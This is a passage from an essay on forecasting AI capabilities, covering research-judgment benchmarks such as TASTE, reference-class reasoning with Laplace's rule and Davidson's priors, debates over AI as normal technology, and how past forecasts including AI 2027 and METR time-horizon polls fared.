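But models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably clear the bar without being useful. The ratings have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

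METR's reviews of individual models show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on conceptual arguments and one based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A later model, Mythos 5.2, did very well on the training contest, which was one of the main reasons METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1. METR limited that judgment to verifiable tasks.

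### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured judgment with a simpler task. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers.

It was hard to find pairs on which the researchers agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set separately on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, barely better than a coin toss. It rose to 68% for revised scores that researchers were highly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, for which estimated agreement was 77%.

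The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model is very likely worse than the researchers, but its lead over random guessing could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. These models should have done better if coding ability carried over to research judgment.

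Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If these pairs are among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Better instructions or training might correct such a specific error, and the researchers think future models could close the gap.

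Even a perfect score on TASTE would show only that a model shares researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on human opinions, but ones that are easier to collect. It reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to the conference ICLR and uses the reviewers' scores for soundness as labels. That is about 12 times as many items as TASTE has, and conferences produce more every year.

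### Consistency and vision

Unchecked work also requires more consistency. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error only 54% of the time. If an automatic test catches every error and the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 98%. An unreliable agent can therefore be very useful for coding but much less useful for equally long jobs without tests.

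*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every try in 85.8% of the families. The weakest models did far worse.

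Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so these percentages don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The five models were from the first half of 2026, so the high scores of the best models in November may partly reflect quick progress.

Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on vision than on text. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of visual questions that models get wrong every time. In one, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 were shown a shelf of law journals with gaps in it, and each wrongly answered on all three tries that two more books wouldn't fit. Elorian picked its examples, so they don't show how common such errors are, but retrying didn't help with these.

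Vision and computer use seem more likely than research judgment to catch up. A question about how many mugs are in a picture has a correct answer, so companies can train models on millions of such questions once they have the pictures.

### How far mathematics resembles coding

Outside coding, AI has made its most dramatic gains in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite two results from 2026. The first is AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. This progress was formally verified, meaning that a computer checked the reasoning line by line. The second is a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The formalisation uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

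Proof checkers give mathematics what matters most in coding, a way to check answers automatically. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. After 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of at least one proof, which the checker can identify with very little computation. Without a checker, someone has to find a correct attempt among hundreds of bad ones. For example, if one research idea in ten is good and a model judges each idea correctly 60% of the time, only 14% of the ideas it approves are good. At 77% accuracy, the share is still only 27%, and generating more ideas doesn't raise it.

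Mathematics also has plenty of practice material. Textbooks and contests supply problems with known answers, and a model can practise on new statements whose proofs a computer can check. Mathematics therefore shows that the success in coding wasn't unique to code, but it is a poor guide to fields without automatic checks.

Still, progress on famous mathematical problems suggests that AI could also improve at other work where the steps are hard to assess but the outcome eventually becomes clear. No program can determine, halfway through an open problem, which approach is promising, so a model that solves one has to choose among approaches or search through a great many of them. To the extent that it chooses well, it has learned a kind of judgment from training that scored only the final answer. A sceptic can reply that a model gets to practise on vast numbers of problems that take minutes,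 while a company strategist sees only a few outcomes in a decade. A proof checker also can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

### What the two views predict for 2027 and 2028

People who expect AI's judgment to follow the coding trend with a delay can point to METR's ratings for evaluation design, which rose within one year. They also argue that general ability should help with any task and that AI companies can afford to buy expert feedback on a large scale. If they are right, the best models should match the researchers' 77% on TASTE, or on a larger version of it, by the end of 2028, and METR's staff should be using some evaluations that AI designed. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

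The opposing view is that models learn judgment from feedback, which is slow and costly to obtain for many important decisions. This view more easily explains why models that excel as agents score near chance on TASTE. On this view, models would keep improving quickly at software and mathematics through 2028, while their scores on research judgment would rise slowly. In other fields, they would improve first where results arrive soonest. Customer support and small machine-learning experiments, where results take hours or days, would come well before drug development or corporate strategy. Progress in each field would also depend on how much companies spend on expert feedback there, so gains in one field wouldn't predict gains in another.

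Current tests may be too small to settle the matter by then. With 92 pairs, a model that scored 70% would be hard to distinguish from one that scored 60%, or from the researchers, who scored 77%. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many pairs, and several researchers have to spend time on each one.

Each view could be right about a different kind of work. A delay of two to four years behind software is a reasonable assumption for computer use, where a program can check the result. Nobody has yet measured a trend for research judgment, so no data support the fixed delay in a forecast that applies the coding trend to it.

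## Choosing past cases to compare with AI

A few years of data can't show how long the coding trend will last, but a forecaster can still ask how similar cases turned out. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) recommended this because experts tend to focus on the details of the case at hand instead. A building project can be likely to run late even when each possible cause, such as a late delivery, a strike or bad weather, is unlikely. If 20 independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying the work, the chance of no delay is only 36%. A planner who considers each problem separately can therefore think the schedule is safer than it is. One who asks how long similar projects usually take doesn't have to foresee which problem will occur. Kahneman later called this the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case the inside view.

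People neglect the outside view even when they have the statistics. *The outside view* describes an experiment in which participants could choose a treatment with a 90% success rate. 90% of participants chose it when it came with a story about a good outcome, but only 39% did when the story was about a bad one. A video of an agent rewriting a large program could sway an AI forecast in a similar way.

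Kahneman and Tversky's method starts with the average for similar cases. The forecaster then moves from that average towards their own estimate, which reflects the details of the case, but only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. The same method applies to time horizons, which have recently doubled every 3.6 months but took 7 months on average from 2019 to 2025. If a fast spell usually keeps half of its extra speed, the forecaster should expect a doubling every 4.8 months. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would then reach about 85 work-years in November 2031, compared with 1,400 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. The figure of half is a guess, and finding a better one requires a set of past cases.

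Forecasters call such a set a reference class, and every case belongs to many of them. To predict a novel's sales, a publisher could look at the author's other books, books on the same topic or all hardback novels. A narrow class may contain too few books, while a broad one may include books that have little in common with the novel. A coding agent is a computer program, a labour-saving invention and a product of machine learning, and each of these classes has a different base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs within the class.

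No general rule picks the right reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects every major account of what probability means, so forecasters can't escape it by calling their numbers personal degrees of belief.

### How long an unbroken trend lasts

Even a forecast based only on the age of a trend depends on such choices. It uses Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened on all n occasions so far, the chance that it happens next time is (n+1)/(n+2). This formula comes from assuming at first that every possible success rate is equally likely, then updating on the n successes. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call the rule the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own.

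The chance that a trend which has held for n years holds for k more is a product of such fractions:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+k)/(n+k+1) = (n+1)/(n+k+1)

Changing only the start date changes the estimated chance that the trend in time horizons will last another five years. Counting from 2019, the trend has held for about seven years, so the chance is 8/13, or 62%. Counting from 2024, it has held for three years, and the chance is 44%. With a single year of data, the chance is 29%.

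The estimate also depends on the length of an "occasion". *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Counting this as one quiet decade gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while counting it as ten quiet years gives 52%. As the periods get shorter, the probability approaches T/(T+t), the formula the paper recommends, where T is the time observed and t is the time ahead.

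Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a more serious fault in Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of success on the first occasion at 50% before any data come in. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Applied to AGI, the rule implies that researchers who started in 1956 had a 91% chance of building it within ten years. Applied to trends, it implies that half break in their first year.

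Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower starting probability, 1/N, chosen from past cases and common sense, and calls the result a semi-informative prior. In its simplest version, adapted here to trends, the chance that a trend lasts k more years is (N+n−1)/(N+n+k−1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a new trend has a one-in-ten chance of breaking in its first year.

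| Unbroken years so far | Laplace's rule, by year | Sevilla and Erdil's formula | Starting chance of a break of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (from 2019) | 62% | 58% | 76% |
| 3 (from 2024) | 44% | 38% | 71% |
| 1 | 29% | 17% | 67% |

With the lower starting chance, the start date changes the answer by 9 percentage points instead of 33. But the answer now depends mostly on the one-in-ten starting chance, which the forecaster has to get from a reference class.

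The figures also depend on what counts as the trend holding. It has held since 2019 if horizons only have to double at least every seven months, but it broke around 2024, when progress sped up, if the doubling time has to stay roughly constant. For one break in seven years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 34% chance of no further break in the next five. The other 66% covers further speedups as well as slowdowns. The formula is also crude because it treats the years as separate tests, although a single new training method may have sustained the trend for several of them.

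### Technologies with long performance records

The cost records of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are the closest match to METR's chart, since both show steady improvement over time. Costs usually kept falling at about their earlier rate, though forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they went. By this comparison, the coding trend should roughly continue, but its level in 2031 is hard to predict with confidence.

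But time horizons have grown much faster than those costs fell, and they are a different kind of quantity. Long records may also exist mainly for products that stayed in use, so they would leave out technologies that stalled early.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest a way to compare cases measured in different units. Two very different projects can be compared by the percentage each went over budget, even if their costs are hard to compare. Similarly, a forecaster could divide each technology's rate of improvement over five years by its rate over the three years before. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pace held. The spread of ratios among technologies that had just sped up would be a better guide to AI than the average rate at which costs fell.

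### General-purpose technologies and slow adoption

Electricity, computers and the internet changed many industries, but slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's economic effects will also be spread over decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and hired workers.

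Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between access and use today. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the models' release.

The follow-up also predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly. The history of electricity therefore can't show whether an agent will be able to complete a year-long software project in 2031. It bears on capability only indirectly. If customers take decades to reorganise their work, AI companies may not earn enough to keep buying several times as much computing power every year.

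Estimates of how slowly people adopted past technologies depend on the dates chosen. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) measures the time from breakthrough to first usable product as 14 years for electricity and 6 for both computing and AI, and calls AI's spread at work "fast but not without precedent". For AI, it counts from AlexNet, an image-recognition system released in 2012, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. But few people had a practical use for GPT-2. If ChatGPT was the first usable product, the interval for AI is ten years, which is longer than for computing.

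*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the speed of adoption depends on the most eager users, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys asked about different uses, so both figures could be right.

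The reply is most convincing about AI companies themselves. Old factories are a poor comparison for these companies because they face little regulation of how they do research, they know the tools well, and their engineers already rely on agents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a broader version of the argument, in which advanced AI overcomes obstacles to its own adoption by adapting to each workplace and learning on the job. Electric motors, by contrast, could not help redesign the factories that used them. There is still little evidence of AI overcoming these obstacles in ordinary companies.

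### Games and self-driving cars

Earlier AI successes give contradictory base rates. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which a better system could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the process took more than two decades, because safety concerns limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

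Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two causes of such delays. Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. Some of those mistakes are hard to foresee. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another.

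Coding agents resemble both cases. An agent can fail a test a million times without hurting anyone, much as AlphaZero could lose games. But some faults appear only when people use the software. The Rust version of Bun, for example, passed every test but still had regressions to repair. The comparison with games therefore fits tasks with good tests, while the comparison with cars fits software for a hospital or a bank, where users will tolerate few failures.

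The AI Futures Project doubts that self-driving cars reveal any lasting limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so a system that learned as efficiently from its experience wouldn't need decades of road data. This is a fair objection to treating 20 years as fixed. But teenagers start with some 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, and nobody knows when AI will learn as efficiently as people do.

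Two cases are too few to establish a base rate, and people remember these two because they are extreme. A fair sample would include speech recognition, translation and promising methods that failed.

### Economic growth over centuries

The economy has the longest record. Its growth sped up over thousands of years, as shown by the world's population doubling in less and less time. If this comparison is accepted, accelerating growth has a precedent. Over the past 150 years, however, income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year, even as electrification, cars, computers and the internet arrived. A forecaster who starts from this period would expect even a very important technology to leave the growth rate about the same.

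The earlier acceleration came from a feedback loop between food, people and ideas, which weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend its revenue on chips to run more copies of its AI researchers. But the old doublings took decades or centuries, so we can't use them to predict whether a new acceleration would arrive by 2031.

Davidson's 2021 report shows one way to handle such long records. With a starting probability of 1/300 a year, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 5000 BC lowers this to 0.22% if an ancient year without AGI is treated as being as informative as a recent one. When Davidson instead weights each year by its economic growth, the chance rises to 2.7%. Ancient years then count for little because the economy grew little in them, so the choice of start date matters much less.

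### When a known mechanism should override the record

Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that people who understand the physics of the sun no longer have to treat every possible rate of sunrises as equally plausible. A base rate is a substitute for knowledge of causes, and forecasters should use that knowledge when they have it.

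The AI Futures Project's case depends on this principle. The project expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years of 2025, and to become so capable that limits inferred from past technologies no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way, although they think obstacles outside the technology would remain.

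However, researchers understand this feedback loop far less well than they understand the Sun. Published estimates of its strength fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. The planners whom Kahneman and Tversky criticised also thought they knew how their projects worked. The feedback loop is a reason to give acceleration more weight, but it is too uncertain to justify discarding the base rates.

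Some smaller parts of the mechanism are certain, such as the limit on reinforcement learning's share of training compute, and in a forecast these should take priority over any past trend.

### Using several classes at once

With so many classes to choose from, each side suspects the other of picking the one that suits it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI belongs with past technologies. The AI Futures Project complains that they dwell on hospital and court software from the 2010s. Narayanan and Kapoor in turn criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users far sooner than Netflix or Spotify. They object that Netflix started with a small catalogue and Spotify started as invitation-only.

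These complaints have some merit. A forecaster can guard against the problem by choosing the reference class and writing down the reason before looking up its base rate. It also helps to test the same reasoning on a case with a known outcome. Someone who expects AI coding to improve the way AlphaZero did should check whether the same argument would have led them to predict in 2017 that self-driving cars would soon be everywhere.

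A forecaster can also use several classes of past cases and state how much weight each one gets. Davidson used four to estimate the chance that the first year of serious effort would produce AGI.

| Past cases | Chance in the first year | Davidson's view of their relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
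| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

From these Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. After also measuring progress by researchers' time and computing power, the report put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. This 2021 estimate is a starting point, not a current forecast, because the method deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. Some of its inputs are also out of date, such as the rate for conjectures, which describes mathematics before AI began to contribute to famous problems.

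A forecaster can change the weights as results come in. Suppose she starts with equal weight on two views of a new trend, one in which it has a 50% chance of breaking in its first year and one in which it has a 10% chance. The probability of three unbroken years was 25% under the first view and 75% under the second, so after three such years the second view should get three times the weight of the first. The probability that the trend lasts another five years is 44% under the first view and 71% under the second, and the weighted average is 64%.

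More forecasts would make these weights more reliable. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. AI in 2031 is a single case, but forecasters can use each class to predict next year's time horizons, revenue and chip prices, then give more weight to the classes whose predictions come closest.

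## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

People have been forecasting AI progress for long enough that past forecasts can serve as a reference class for new ones. Most of the forecasts for which we know what the forecaster predicted, when, and what happened underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The errors are less consistent outside tests.

### Forecasts from before 2025

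In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, so AI reached the level forecast for 2025 in less than a year. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the forecast for June 2022 was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But AI improved more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to fool it.

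The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to advances that AI later made.

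| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better models raise all these scores together, so the four misses are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would therefore understate the chance of all four, putting it at about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

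AI researchers haven't done much better at forecasting more distant events. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

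Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. For the automation of every occupation, which is almost the same event, the corresponding date in the 2023 survey was 2116. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites only 2116, as a reason to doubt short timelines, though someone who preferred short timelines could cite 2047 from the same survey.

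Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used a model instead of a survey. It estimated the computing power needed to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the amount of computation a human brain does. It then estimated when someone could afford that much. The median forecast was around 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022. As a comment on Astral Codex Ten points out, Cotra attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events.

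It is too early to check the forecast, but one of its inputs can be checked. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power required every two to three years. At the midpoint of that range, the requirement would fall 16-fold over a decade, compared with about 9,500-fold at the 2.5-fold yearly gain that Tadepalli estimates. An error in this one rate can move the forecast by many years, even if the biological comparisons are right.

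### Predictions for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

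| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real Python code | 55%, or 71.7% with OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
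| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, partly because they expected companies to train for it and scores to rise quickly to the maximum. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

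The survey's forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

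The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, forecast much too little progress. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

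Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a steady exponential trend it takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who think in percentage points will therefore underestimate future progress on a benchmark most when its scores are still low.

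### Time horizons in 2026

The forecasts most relevant to a five-year extrapolation concern METR's time horizons. Around the end of 2025, when the longest measured 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll about how long it would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median of roughly 22 hours.

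Cotra's median forecast in January was similar, at 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. Cotra also suspected that horizons might rise sharply once agents could do a week or two of work, because people usually divide longer projects into pieces of about that size.

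So far the January forecast looks better than the correction. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's first median and the staff poll. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had moved to harder tasks and the year wasn't over. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, much slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would imply. Either the two sets of tasks aren't comparable or the 12-hour estimate was too high. That estimate was very uncertain, so it was weak evidence for raising a forecast fourfold.

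In August 2025, by contrast, Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, after horizons fell well short of the 8 hours that had seemed possible. Greenblatt also predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days. In a reply on its blog, Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research (2025), explains that the lower estimate was based on the whole year's evidence, not mainly on GPT-5.

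At one doubling every 170 days, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 15 hours by November 2026. The reported 27 hours is 1.8 times as long and corresponds to a doubling about every 128 days. Greenblatt also expected a two-week horizon, or 80 hours of work, around the start of 2028. At METR's latest pace, models would reach that horizon in spring 2027. Greenblatt was right that 2025 had fallen short of the fastest scenario, but progress then sped up instead of settling near one doubling every 170 days.

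The 80% horizon also grew faster than most people expected. Todd reports that most forecasters on the expert panel predicted it would reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours still looked on track in October.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) said that agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year before. That is at least threefold growth. If the length exactly tripled again, it would reach an hour and a half by February 2027, but the best models reached three hours within two months of the report. Much of the gap already existed when the report was published, since GPT-5 had an 80% horizon (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) of 25 minutes in August 2025. Some of the people who worked on the report acknowledged the problem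 in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This fairly summarizes the uncertainty, but any outcome would fit it, so it can't be scored without probabilities.

Cotra did give probabilities for the other 2026 forecasts. In January, Cotra chose an easier task and a harder one in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, scored these forecasts in August. AI had beaten Pokémon games and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel from a short prompt. It was unclear whether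 AI had organised a child's birthday party, and a coherent four-minute video seemed close.

AI had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, but it was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But the stated probabilities imply that AI would complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by December, and the August count was consistent with that. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish a slightly cautious forecaster from a well-calibrated one.

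### AI 2027's dated predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research by 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were later. They should therefore have expected the scenario to run somewhat ahead of reality.

| Prediction | Predicted date | Result |
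|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 65% on OSWorld | August 2025 | 62% in late September, on a revised version |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate of $18 billion | Late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate of $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| 80% time horizon of about three work-weeks | End of 2026 | Below 27 hours for public models in November |

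In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the 16 months since the scenario was published had brought about 12 months of the progress it predicted. Some of the increase may come from a change in the grading, because Lifland and colleagues had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction, which had been wrong.

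The time-horizon prediction now looks like one of the largest misses. The predicted horizon was three work-weeks, or 120 hours, but even the 50% horizon of the best public models was only 27 hours. That is less than a quarter of the prediction, a gap of at least seven months at the current doubling time. Companies' unreleased models may be closer. The same forecast had seemed on schedule in February, but its curve steepens during 2026.

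The estimated effect of AI on research went from behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it within months. The scenario was marked down heavily on this measure in the first grading. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a reply to readers that this was partly because the forecasters had concluded from METR's 2025 trial that AI was helping less at the start than they had assumed. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That result depends on METR's uncertain estimate of how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

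The scenario did worse on politics and institutions. China hadn't merged its AI projects by mid-2026, AI companies' security was probably weaker than predicted, and the survey chosen to track public attention showed no increase. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside count, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind. The rest were emerging or untestable. It also noted that AI found serious software flaws by itself about a year earlier than the scenario predicted.

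### Errors on tests, money and society

Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue more consistently than benchmark results, even though companies are slow to adopt new tools. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters on the same panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%.

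Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most of the panel expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is compatible with the surprise about revenue, because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American output.

Forecasters have overestimated how quickly the public and governments would react. The AI Digest's participants expected public concern to grow about fivefold, but it grew by only about 50%. *AI 2027* made the same mistake in its predictions about public attention and China. Revenue and test scores can follow a trend for years, but a government's reaction may depend on one event or decision, so forecasters have little to extrapolate from.

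### Whether experts beat generalists

On AI questions in the 2022 tournament, experts assigned 2.5 times as much probability to the actual outcomes as superforecasters did. Todd compared recent forecasts and also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

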